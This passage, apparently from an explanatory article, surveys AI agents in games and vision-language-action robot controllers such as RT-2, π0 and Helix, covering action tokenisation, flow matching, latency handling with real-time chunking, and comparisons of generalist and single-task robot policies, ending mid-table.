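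Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 518 web games and tested it on 50 others. Its average progress through the tasks in the test games rose from 14.3% to 31.2%, on a measure that gives partial credit. The game pauses while the model chooses each action, which makes the test easier than SIMA's in one important respect. Small programs, written by a coding agent for each game, supplied 87.7% of the training examples and served as a cheaper replacement for the specialist agents that taught Gato.

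Much of the difficulty in an unfamiliar game can lie in working out the rules. On *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 games published in August 2026, a Gemini model beat 18 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when it was given them. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, but this is a lenient human baseline because no single person had to beat all 70.

In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four copies of a general-purpose coding agent, with no special training for the game, had defeated its final boss, the Ender Dragon, from a random starting point. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, included 605 deaths and cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices. The median human player needs 45 hours to finish the main story, while the record for a random world is under seven minutes. Earlier agents trained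 specifically for *Minecraft* had got as far as collecting diamonds and making diamond tools.

The four agents played by writing 2,783 short programs for an open-source library that reports a player's position and surroundings as text and carries out orders such as walking to a point or attacking. They never saw the screen or pressed a key. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, so the language model planned and debugged while ordinary code handled the movement in between. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, on the Easy setting. SIMA 2 had to work from pixels in real time, so the two *Minecraft* results measure different abilities. Much of the gap between an untuned Gemini's 7.0% in 2025 and the dragon kill in 2026 may come from the interface as well as from the better model.

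## How does a language model become a robot controller?

Developers turn a language model into a robot controller, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), by letting it take in camera images and training it further on robot recordings. Unlike Gato, which started from random weights, a VLA starts from a network that has already learned a great deal from the web. Robot recordings are scarce compared with web pages, so developers hope this knowledge will make up for some of the missing robot data. Google published the two systems that established the method, PaLM-E and RT-2, in March and July 2023.

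### PaLM-E wrote orders for a second network

*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) started from PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. It adds encoders that convert an image or a list of object positions to vectors of the same length as those PaLM uses for words. These vectors can go anywhere in a sentence that a word could, so a prompt can include two photographs in the middle of a question.

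PaLM-E outputs only text, so it needs a second, smaller policy to move the robot. If a person says they spilled a drink, PaLM-E's plan might be to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and put it down. In the kitchen experiments, the second policy was RT-1, an earlier Google network with 35 million parameters that takes an image and a short instruction and outputs arm commands. RT-1 carried out each step, and PaLM-E then received a new image and could change its plan.

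Only 8.9% of PaLM-E's training mix came from robots, and nearly all the rest was web images with captions or questions. To test whether the other data helped, Driess and colleagues gave the model 320 examples of each of two simulated planning problems, such as working out which block to move first. A version trained only on data from the robot being tested solved 30.6% and 32.9% of new problems, while a version trained on the full mix solved 74.1% and 74.6%. The full mix also included data from two other robots, so the web data may not account for the whole gain. The full mix helped much less when the model had the complete dataset of 96,000 scenes, raising the scores from 96.0% and 93.4% to 97.5% and 95.2%. In these tests PaLM-E only wrote the plans, and other software handled the movements.

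Robot training also interfered with the models' language abilities. The smallest PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its original performance on text-generation tests, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 3.9%.

### RT-2 wrote the movements itself

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed the second policy. They trained two Google vision-language models, PaLI-X and the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E, to answer the question "what action should the robot take?" with a string of numbers. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217".

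RT-2 divides each continuous value into 256 equal bins, much as Gato used 1,024. The position and rotation numbers are changes from the gripper's current pose, not coordinates in the room. The examples in the RT-2 paper cluster around 128, so the ranges are probably symmetrical around zero. On that assumption, the string means roughly this:

| Numbers | Command | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
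| 1 | Flag for ending the attempt | Probably "carry on", since the paper's examples of movements in progress all begin with 1 |
| 128, 91, 241 | Change in position along the x, y and z axes | 0%, −29% and +89% of the largest step |
| 5, 101, 127 | Change in rotation around the x, y and z axes | −96%, −21% and 0% of the largest turn |
| 217 | Gripper extension | 85% of the way through its range |

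The robot makes this movement, its camera takes a new image, and RT-2 receives the same question again. A task may take dozens of rounds.

PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it could use those to represent actions. PaLM-E had no such tokens, so Brohan and colleagues reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to that purpose. Neither model needed new parameters, and the same weights could answer questions about photographs and move the arm. When the prompt asks for an action, the software lets the model choose only action tokens, so the robot never receives ordinary words.

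Another variant generated a short plan before the numbers that command the arm. When asked to bring a drink, it generated a plan to pick up a can of 7up, then the arm command. This variant combined PaLM-E's planning and RT-1's control in one network.

The robot data came from the RT-1 project, in which people steered 13 robots through tasks in office kitchens over 17 months. Lee puts the total at more than 130,000 demonstrations. Training on these alone could erase what the model had learned from the web, so Brohan and colleagues mixed web examples into every batch. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

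RT-2 compared training on robot data alone with training on a mix of robot and web data, testing each model on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The 55-billion-parameter version succeeded 52% of the time with robot data alone and 63% with the mix. The 5-billion-parameter version improved only from 42% to 44%, but the same network without web pretraining succeeded 9% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with a pretrained model, with a smaller gain from continuing to train on web data.

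### What RT-2 learned from the web

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials in total, and trained RT-1 and RT-2 on the same robot recordings. The main success rates were:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that need web knowledge or reasoning | 17% | 60% | 40% |

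RT-2 had at least 340 times as many parameters as RT-1 but did no better on familiar tasks. It did better only when a task involved something new. Size alone can't explain that advantage, because a large network without pretraining did badly. Part of the PaLM-E version's score may come from its earlier training, which included images of similar robot scenes, though without arm commands.

The best-known test used framed photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. When the operator asked the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it did, even though she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told an interviewer that this was "the moment where it clicked for us that it could actually work".

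The success rates in this test are less impressive. Each model made five attempts for each of the three celebrities. The better RT-2 succeeded in 8 of its 15 attempts (53%), the PaLM-E version in 5 and RT-1 in 3. A robot that always delivered the can to a randomly chosen photograph would succeed a third of the time, and would reach 8 or more successes in about 9% of such tests. The tests with symbols are much stronger evidence. When asked to move objects to a particular number, picture or shape, the better RT-2 succeeded 82% of the time on average and RT-1 16%, with 50 attempts each.

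RT-2 could apply the skills in its robot data to many new objects and in new places without further training, but it did not learn new motions from the web. The robot data covered seven skills, including picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding and grasping an object by its handle. In a separate tabletop experiment, a smaller version correctly moved to a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table. One would expect these failures from the training data, since web pages can show or describe wiping but don't contain the arm commands for it.

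### Why binned numbers gave way to continuous ones

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, kept RT-2's binned format. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenVLA learned well from recordings with few commands per second but struggled with faster ones. One cause is long token sequences. Another is that when a smooth movement is recorded with many commands per second, each command is almost the same as the one before, so a network can predict the next token quite well by copying the last one, and it learns little about the task.

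Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points. They divided the same curves into 25 to 800 steps. With binned tokens, the error rose steeply as the steps became finer, until the network just repeated its first value, even though the curves were no harder to draw.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) represents movements as decimal numbers instead of tokens. The model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and adds an action expert. This is a smaller set of weights (300 million) that handles joint readings and movements. It uses the language model's internal results at every layer and outputs actions in chunks of 50.

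The simplest way to train such an expert would be to have it predict one chunk and penalise the distance from the recorded one. But if half the demonstrators approach a red block from the left and half from the right, the best single prediction under a squared penalty is the average of the two, which may run straight into the block. π0 therefore uses flow matching, which lets the network learn both options. Training minimises

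L(θ) = E‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖², where A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

Here A is a recorded chunk, o is the observation together with the instruction, ε is random noise with the same shape as A, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. In words, the software spoils a recorded movement with noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real movement. (The paper prints the target as ε − A, which has the wrong sign for its own way of generating actions.)

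For a single velocity of 0.5, noise of −1.1 and τ = 0.25, the blended value is −0.7 and the correct output is 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6. Three quarters of the way remains, and −0.7 + 0.75 × 1.6 brings the value back to 0.5. When the robot is running there is no recorded movement, so the action expert starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v_θ(A^τ, o).

Different noise samples may produce approaches from the left or the right, but none should produce an average of the two.

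Black and colleagues compared π0 with OpenVLA on five tasks, such as folding a shirt and clearing a table, after training both on the same data. π0 scored far higher, even when trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. Each score is an average over ten attempts and includes partial credit. OpenVLA lacked both flow matching and action chunks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flow matching. Black and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's poor performance mainly to the lack of action chunks.

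### FAST, or better tokens

Pertsch and colleagues kept the tokens but compressed the movements first, using a technique from JPEG images:

1. The software rescales each command so that nearly all its values lie between −1 and 1.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each command's values over the chunk as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe the overall shape of the movement, and fast ones describe sudden changes.
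3. The software multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds it, which turns most of the fast waves into zeros.
4. It lists the slow waves first and merges common combinations into single tokens, much as a text tokeniser merges letters into word pieces.

Suppose a gripper moves at a steady velocity of 0.5 for 50 steps. Binning produces 50 identical tokens. The cosine transform, in its usual normalisation, produces one nonzero value, 0.5 × √50 ≈ 3.54, and 49 zeros. After scaling and rounding, the 3.54 becomes 35, which decodes to a velocity of 0.495.

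Trained on 10,000 hours of robot data, a version of π0 that used FAST tokens matched the original with as little as a fifth of the training. But it ran slowly because it produced tokens one at a time. *FASTer* (2025) presents a successor that runs faster because it learns its own compression and predicts tokens in blocks.

*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison of output formats so far, testing four of them on the same vision-language model with the same data and training settings. On 24 simulated humanoid tasks, FAST tokens succeeded 45.0% of the time, two kinds of flow matching 48.9% and 52.8%, and a small network that directly predicts one chunk 53.8%. With a simulated WidowX arm, FAST reached 35.6% and all three continuous methods about 65%. Continuous output helped in these tests, but flow matching did not improve on direct prediction. Perhaps the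 demonstrations in these benchmarks are usually too similar for averaging to do harm. Pertsch and colleagues got a result more favorable to tokens on real robots with far more robot data, so the simulated scores may not establish which format is better.

### Protecting the language model from the action expert

A new action expert starts with random weights. Training works backwards through the network from the error, computing a correction for each weight, called a gradient. The expert uses the language model's internal results, so its gradients also change the language model's weights. At first the expert's outputs are nearly meaningless, and these corrections can damage weights that encode knowledge such as what a spoon is.

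Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that this slowed training and made robots worse at following instructions. In one example, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the language model's weights would protect them, but a model never trained on robot data doesn't extract the information the expert needs, and policies trained with frozen weights scored 0%.

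Knowledge insulation stops the expert's gradients from reaching the language model and gives the language model a training signal of its own. In slightly simplified form, the combined objective is

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p(sⱼ | s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁, o) + α‖v_θ(A^τ, sg(h)) − (A − ε)‖².

The first part trains the language model to predict tokens s, which include text and FAST versions of the recorded movements. The mask m selects which tokens count. The second part is the flow-matching loss from π0, weighted by α. The action expert receives the language model's internal results, h, through a stop-gradient, sg, which leaves them unchanged but prevents the flow-matching loss from adjusting the language model. Each recorded movement is therefore used twice, as tokens for the language model and as decimal numbers for the expert. On the robot, only the expert produces movements, so the slow token-by-token output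 is used only in training. The training mix also includes general image-and-text data, as RT-2's did.

### Pretraining the action expert

*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) attributes the damage to the training data. A robot recording may contain hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction. If the robot puts the red block on the blue one in every recording that shows a red, a blue and a green block, the action expert can succeed without using the instruction. An expert that starts from random weights tends to learn this shortcut, and its gradients then train the language model to neglect language too.

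Their remedy follows from splitting the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) · p(ℓ | v, a).

The first factor is how plausible an action a is in the scene v, whatever the instruction. The second is how well the instruction ℓ fits that action. Xu and colleagues first train the action expert on images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen. Then they add the instructions and train the whole network.

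In a simulated pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, the model scored 56% with ordinary joint training and 58% with knowledge insulation alone. Pretraining the action expert raised the score to 74% with insulation and 84% without it, when the expert's gradients could reach the language model. A pretrained action expert thus seems to improve the language model it is attached to, which makes insulation less necessary.

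In real-robot tests with unfamiliar objects, and sometimes unfamiliar containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place attempts. π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model that uses insulation, succeeded in 36. The two models also differ in their vision-language model and pretraining data, so the simulated comparison is better evidence for the method. Following new instructions remains difficult. On a simulated benchmark that moves the objects or names a different target from the one in training, the best version of APT averaged 27%, π0.5 11%, and both π0 and OpenVLA 0%.

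*AR-VLA* (Hu, Zaech and colleagues, 2026) pretrains the action expert on movements alone, where it learns to predict the next movement from the previous ones. On the robot, the action expert keeps a running memory of what it has done, whereas most VLAs start afresh with each new image. AR-VLA's movements were much smoother than those of comparable models, and its success rates were as high or higher.

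### Predicting video along with actions

A world action model is a policy that learns to predict future video, usually in compressed form, along with actions. Gato's training did not include video prediction. Many world action models reuse parts of video generators, which learned from footage of things moving, just as VLAs reuse models that learned from captions and text.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, distinguish four things that such a model can learn from an observation o, an instruction ℓ, actions a and future images z:

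- **Behaviour cloning**, p(a | o, ℓ), which is the imitation that ordinary VLAs learn.
- **Video generation**, p(z | o, ℓ), or what the scene will look like as the task proceeds.
- **Forward dynamics**, p(z | o, a, ℓ), or what a given action will lead to.
- **Inverse dynamics**, p(a | o, z, ℓ), or which action leads to a given future.

The models were trained in pairs, with the action part able to use the predicted video in only one model of each pair. On a benchmark with changed lighting, camera angles, layouts and wording, access to the video raised the success rate by 16.1 and 14.9 percentage points. On familiar tasks, it lowered the rate by 2.3 and 4.0 points. Adding any of the other three objectives to behaviour cloning also generally hurt performance on familiar tasks.

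Tang and colleagues then altered the predicted video while the policies were running. Adding strong noise changed the actions by less than 1% and did not substantially affect success. Reversing the order of the predicted frames cut success by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions and by 6 to 11 points on familiar tasks. The policies apparently rely on the order of events in the predicted video and make little use of its exact content.

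## How can a large, slow model control a robot in real time?

A robot may need 20 to 200 commands a second. A large model that takes 0.3 seconds per output is too slow to process a new observation for every command. Developers get around this by having the model predict many commands at once, often while the robot is still carrying out earlier ones, or by using a smaller network for high-frequency control.

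Reed and colleagues kept Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters because of this limit, but they expected better hardware and architectures to raise it over time.

A year later, RT-2 got past this limit by running on remote computers. Its largest version was too big for the desktop machines and on-robot chips that usually control robots, so Brohan and colleagues ran it on a group of Google's AI chips and had the robots query it over the network. One such service could control several robots, but slowly. The table compares RT-2 with other systems. The figures for OpenVLA and π0.5 come from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). Black was also the first author of the π0 paper.

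| System | Parameters | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | Each command follows its image by 280 milliseconds (ms) |
| Gato | 1.18 billion | 20 commands a second |
| π0.5 | About 3.3 billion | 76 ms for a chunk of 50 commands, on a consumer graphics card |
| RT-2, smaller version | 5 billion | About 5 commands a second |
| OpenVLA, tuned for speed | 7 billion | 321 ms per output at best, on a data-centre chip |
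| RT-2, largest version | 55 billion | 1 to 3 commands a second |

Delay depends on more than model size. RT-1 had a thirtieth of Gato's parameters but a longer delay, partly by choice. Its developers made the robot always wait 280 ms, the longest total delay they had seen, so that commands would arrive at a steady rate (*RT-1*, 2022). When Black and colleagues later ran π0.5 on a mobile robot, using their own method for computing actions while the robot moves, the total delay was 139 ms. The model accounted for 97 ms, and the network connection, image resizing and other software for the rest.

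### Acting on old images

A model can predict a chunk of many actions in one run, so it doesn't have to run once for every command. π0.5 predicts 50 actions at a time for a robot that executes 50 a second, so each chunk covers one second of movement. In the simplest arrangement, the robot executes part of a chunk, stops, and waits for the next one.

*vla.cpp* (2026) measured what the waiting costs. A robot arm executed 25 actions at 20 per second and then paused for a new chunk. If a chunk supplies S actions, Δt is the time between actions and L is the wait, the average rate is roughly

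f = S / (L + SΔt).

The same model ran on four computing setups, with waits from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds. The formula gives 18.4 actions a second for the shortest wait and 5.1 for the longest, and the measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0. In the parcel-handling tests in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), each extra 100 ms of delay added about 0.7 seconds per parcel, because the robot waits many times while handling each one.

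Pauses also make the robot stop at points where the demonstrators kept moving, which puts the policy in situations its training data doesn't cover. If the commands set forces instead of positions, the robot can't simply hold still while it waits.

The alternative is asynchronous execution, in which the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Black and colleagues define the inference delay d as the number of control steps that pass in the meantime:

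d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋,

where δ is the computing time and the brackets mean rounding down. At 50 commands a second, Δt is 20 ms, so a delay of 0.3 seconds gives d = 15. The robot sends off an image, follows the old chunk for another 15 steps, and only then receives the new chunk. The first 15 actions in the new chunk were meant for moments that have already passed, so the robot skips them. If it then executes the next 25, the last one depends on an image that is almost 0.8 seconds old. An arm working from such an old image could miss a block on a conveyor belt.

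The delay depends heavily on where the model runs. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) lists estimates of the delay for π0, including two steps with a chip on the robot, three with a powerful server nearby over a 4G connection, and 13 with a slow cloud connection. These estimates are calculated from hardware specifications and look optimistic, since the calculated time is 31 ms for the graphics card on which Black and colleagues measured 76 ms for the closely related π0.5.

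### Real-time chunking

Switching from one chunk to the next can make the robot move abruptly. Suppose the old chunk takes the gripper over an obstacle, and the new one, which starts from different random noise, takes it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, the gripper lurches from one path to the other. Averaging the two paths instead may steer it into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. They treat this as inpainting, the technique that image generators use to fill in a missing part of a picture. For a chunk of H = 50 actions, a delay of d = 15 and s = 25 actions executed per chunk, the new chunk has three stretches:

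- **Actions 1 to 15 are frozen.** The robot will execute the old chunk's versions of these before the new chunk is ready, so the new chunk has to agree with them.
- **Actions 16 to 25 are open to revision.** The old chunk covers them too, but the model can still change them in response to the new image.
- **Actions 26 to 50 are new.** The old chunk ends before them.

A weight Wᵢ sets how closely each action has to match the old chunk. It is 1 for the frozen actions and 0 for the new ones. In between,

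Wᵢ = cᵢ(e^cᵢ − 1) / (e − 1), where cᵢ = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1),

with i counted from zero. In this example, the weight drops from 0.78 for the 16th action to 0.15 for the 21st and 0.005 for the 25th, so the new image has more influence on actions further ahead.

π0.5 uses flow matching with five steps. At each one, real-time chunking takes the network's predicted direction, v, estimates what the finished chunk will be, Â = A^τ + (1 − τ)v, and adjusts the direction:

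v′ = v + g · (A_old − Â)ᵀ diag(W) ∂Â/∂A^τ.

The added term changes the unfinished chunk to reduce the weighted difference between the estimate and the old chunk. The strength of this correction is g = min(5, (τ² + (1 − τ)²) / (τ(1 − τ))). Without the cap of 5, it would be infinite at the first step, where τ = 0. The extra calculation raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms, but the model needs no retraining. When Black and colleagues matched only the frozen actions, the new chunk could still switch to another path, especially when the delay was short.

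They tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in network cables and folding laundry. In some attempts they added 100 or 200 ms of artificial delay, which brought the total delay to about 11 or 16 steps. Each method had 10 attempts per task at each delay, making 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time in all. The score was the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. It fell steadily as the delay grew when the robot paused between chunks, but did not fall with real-time chunking. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms so hard at the longer delays that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

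Real-time chunking's lead over the other methods was statistically significant only with the added delay. Some of that lead came from better movement, because the robot still finished its tasks sooner after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses. Real-time chunking also had a large advantage in final score on the candle task, which allowed no second try. However, ten attempts per condition is a small sample, and legged robots were tested only in simulation. The method also can't handle a delay longer than half the chunk. That limit is half a second for π0.5, and the largest RT-2, which produces one to three outputs a second, would be near or over it.

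### Newer ways to handle delay

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (December 2025) trains the network to continue from actions that are already committed, so it needs no correction at run time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a similar design. Its computation takes 80 ms on a consumer graphics card, and the committed actions always last at least that long, so the robot never runs out of commands.

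Agouzoul compared four methods on 40 simulated tasks, using SmolVLA, a model with about 600 million parameters. Each figure below is an approximate success rate from 400 attempts:

| Method | How it works | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | Starts the new chunk as soon as it is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | Guides the new chunk towards the old one | 75% | 20% |
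| Training-time version | Learns to continue from committed actions | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH | Tells the network where the arm will be when the new chunk starts | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | A small second network corrects every action using the newest image | 70% | 58% |

VLASH's figures are an upper bound because the test supplied true future arm positions, which no real robot would have. That leaves A2C2 as the best method for long delays. Its second network takes only about 7 ms per correction. On a separate set of simulated physics tasks, A2C2 succeeded more than 90% of the time at a delay of eight steps, while plain switching dropped below 40%.

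Real-time chunking did much worse here than on Black and colleagues' robots, where a delay of 16 steps did no visible harm. Black and colleagues used π0.5, a far larger model than SmolVLA, and their robots could retry most tasks until time ran out, which may have hidden some mistakes. Agouzoul also took each method's settings from its original paper instead of retuning them. The two results don't establish how much delay real-time chunking can tolerate.

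Several other projects from 2026 try to shorten the wait. *FlashVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 spends 75% of its computing time producing actions after it has processed the images. FlashVLA's own model almost finishes the next actions while later ones are still mostly noise, which makes it up to 2.43 times as fast per action and allows at least 30 commands a second on one graphics card. *RAVEL* (2026) also refines pending actions continuously, and updates the camera information in the background. *When to Switch* (2026) makes longer chunks reliable, which helps when computing a chunk takes longer than executing one. However, longer chunks don't make the images more recent, and *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) points out that delay makes the robot rely more on predictions that lie further ahead of the image they are based on.

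### Dual-system designs

A2C2 pairs a slow model with a small, fast one, and dual-system designs build the whole robot controller this way. Their developers often call the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for deliberate and automatic thinking.

Four systems from early 2025 differ in what the slow part sends to the fast one: Figure's *Helix*, a controller for the company's humanoid robots; NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), an open model for humanoids and robot arms; Physical Intelligence's *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025); and Google's first *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

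| System | Slow part | Fast part | What passes between them | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 times a second | 80 million, 200 commands a second | One continuous vector | Together |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion, 10 times a second | About 0.9 billion, 120 commands a second | Features from a middle layer | Together, except for the language weights |
| Hi Robot | 3 billion, about once a second | About 3.3 billion (π0), in chunks | Written subgoals | Separately |
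| Gemini Robotics | Cloud model, responds in under 160 ms | Decoder on the robot, 50 commands a second | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Helix's slow part condenses the scene and the instruction into a single vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. The fast part uses each vector for roughly 22 to 29 commands before the next one arrives. It also receives the camera images directly, so it can react to a moving object between vectors. Figure trained both parts end to end, so errors in the robot's movements also adjusted the slow part's weights. Knowledge insulation would prevent this. During training, Figure offset the timing of the two parts' inputs to match the delay on the real robot, so the fast part learned to work with a slightly outdated vector. Both parts run on two low-power chips inside the robot. Figure says Helix is as fast as its fastest single-task policies,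 but gives no success rates or trial counts.

GR00T N1 passes on much more information. Its fast part uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant tokens, to read the slow part's internal features for the images and the instruction. These features come from the language model's 12th layer. NVIDIA found that using this layer instead of the last one made the system faster and more successful. The system takes 63.9 ms to compute 16 actions, which last 133 ms at 120 commands a second. The joints therefore receive commands much more often than the robot takes in a new image. Joint training changed only the image encoder and the action part because the language weights stayed frozen, although *GR00T N1* describes the two parts as jointly trained end to end.

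In Hi Robot, the slow part instructs the fast part in sentences that a person can read. If a user asks for a vegetarian sandwich, for example, the slow part may write "pick up one piece of lettuce". It writes a new subgoal every second, or immediately when the user speaks. Shi and colleagues started both parts from the same 3-billion-parameter model and trained them separately. Speed isn't the reason for this split, since the fast part is at least as large as the slow one and still depends on action chunks.

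Google placed the large part of Gemini Robotics in the cloud. The system takes about 250 ms to turn a camera image into a chunk of actions, or about 12 steps at 50 commands a second. It still beat two other multi-task policies that ran on a computer next to the robot, though probably because its underlying model is much stronger. Another version writes out the path that each hand should follow over the next second, and the decoder on the robot turns this into commands. This raised success rates on unfamiliar tasks that required reasoning. However, cloud connections can slow down or drop out. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) adds that features from the cloud describe the scene when the camera captured it, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts.

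The fast part of some controllers is not learned. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra chose motion targets, and ordinary software turned each target into 25 commands a second.

### Is a divided model still one model?

Helix can reasonably be called one model in the sense of shared weights. It contains two networks, but every task uses both, and Figure trained them together with no fine-tuning for particular tasks. GR00T N1 also starts as one set of weights, with small separate input and output layers for each type of robot. NVIDIA then fine-tunes a copy for each robot body, so an operator with several kinds of robot would end up with several sets of weights. Hi Robot combines two separately trained models, but both handle many tasks, so it isn't a collection of task-specific models.

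Figure later moved away from a single jointly trained model. Its *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) added a third network, with 10 million parameters, that keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to its joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network entirely in simulation and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company calls the result "a single neural system", and the networks do work as one in the product, but they were not all trained together.

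Hi Robot provides the clearest test of what splitting the model gains. Shi and colleagues trained a single undivided model on the same data, including the artificial user requests they had generated for the slow part. People who didn't know which system they were watching scored 20 attempts per task for each. The undivided model followed instructions less well, often clearing the whole table when the user had asked it to remove only the yellowish things. When a human expert wrote the subgoals, the fast part carried them out almost flawlessly, so most failures came from choosing the wrong subgoal. Replacing the slow part with GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, made the subgoals far less accurate and produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle".

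This experiment supports writing down a subgoal and revising it every second, but it doesn't show that the job needs two networks. Shi and colleagues write that the separation is "not fundamental" and suggest merging both roles into one model. A variant of RT-2 had already used a single set of weights to generate a short plan before each arm command. Figure, NVIDIA and Google didn't publish a similar comparison for their designs. Splitting a model for speed has a drawback, according to Black and colleagues, because the fast part has to stay small. The network that directly controls the movement then has the least capacity, which may matter most in tasks that demand precision.

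## Does a robot policy trained on many tasks beat one trained on a single task?

A robot policy trained on many tasks usually beats a single-task policy if developers first fine-tune it on that task. Without fine-tuning, it did about as well as the single-task policy in simulation and somewhat worse on real robots in the most careful comparison so far. The fine-tuned copy is itself a specialist, though it may need far less data than a policy trained only on that task.

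### RoboCat against its specialists

Gato's transfer results varied from task to task, and its tasks had little in common. RoboCat, its 2023 successor, controls only robot arms. DeepMind trained it on 240 simulated and real tasks, such as stacking blocks, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs. Bousmalis and colleagues compared it with several kinds of specialist model, generally over at least 100 attempts per task.

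In simulation, the specialists were the reinforcement learning agents that had produced RoboCat's training data. RoboCat came within about 10% of their success rates at stacking and pyramid building, but not at tower building. The specialists received exact object positions from the simulator, whereas RoboCat had to locate the objects in camera images, a disadvantage unrelated to being a generalist. On real arms, where the specialists also relied on cameras, RoboCat stacked better than the agents it had learned from.

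In another comparison, a real robot arm stacked five sets of oddly shaped blocks. RoboCat succeeded in 80% of its attempts on average, a stacking specialist trained by imitation in 79%, and Gato in 78%. Although the averages were close, RoboCat beat the specialist by 87% to 75% on the first set and lost by 68% to 88% on the fifth.

Bousmalis and colleagues compared RoboCat with single-task policies built from networks pretrained on images. They tried 59 designs, kept the best two, and trained a separate copy for each task on the same successful recordings that RoboCat used. RoboCat did better on most tasks, most clearly on real robots, where each task had fewer recordings. This advantage depended on model size. A smaller RoboCat, with 364 million parameters, matched the single-task policies at stacking and pyramid building but did worse at tower building. The full version had 1.18 billion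 parameters, roughly three to six times as many as one single-task network.

Training on extra tasks also improved RoboCat's performance on the original ones. A limited version, trained on only some of the stacking and building tasks, did worse on those tasks than the full version. Gato, by contrast, played Atari worse than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. Training on one robot arm task probably helps more with other arm tasks than training on other tasks helps with Atari.

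Even so, a generalist can be much worse than a fine-tuned copy. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, a copy of the limited RoboCat stacked a blue block on a green one with a real arm 88% of the time, compared with 60% for Gato. Without fine-tuning, the final RoboCat succeeded only 45% of the time, even though its training data included recordings of the task.

### Toyota's blind comparison

The most careful test of multi-task training is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). The team calls a policy trained on many manipulation tasks a "large behavior model," and it trained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About a third of those hours came from the institute's own collection, mostly with two-armed robots, and the rest came from public data.

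For each test task, the team compared a single-task policy trained from scratch with the generalist, as it was and after fine-tuning on that task. All the policies had the same architecture. Each made 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation. On the real robots, the policies ran in random order, and the supervisor didn't know which one was running. An overlay on the camera image helped the supervisor put the objects in the same starting positions for each policy. Other staff later rechecked about 27% of the real attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

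The table counts the tasks on which the generalist's success rate differed from the single-task policy's by a statistically significant amount. "Known" tasks were in the generalist's training data. The changed conditions included new lighting, camera positions, objects and robot stations.

| Test | Generalist as it is | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 known tasks, simulation, familiar conditions | Better on 3, worse on 4 | Better on 3, worse on 1 |
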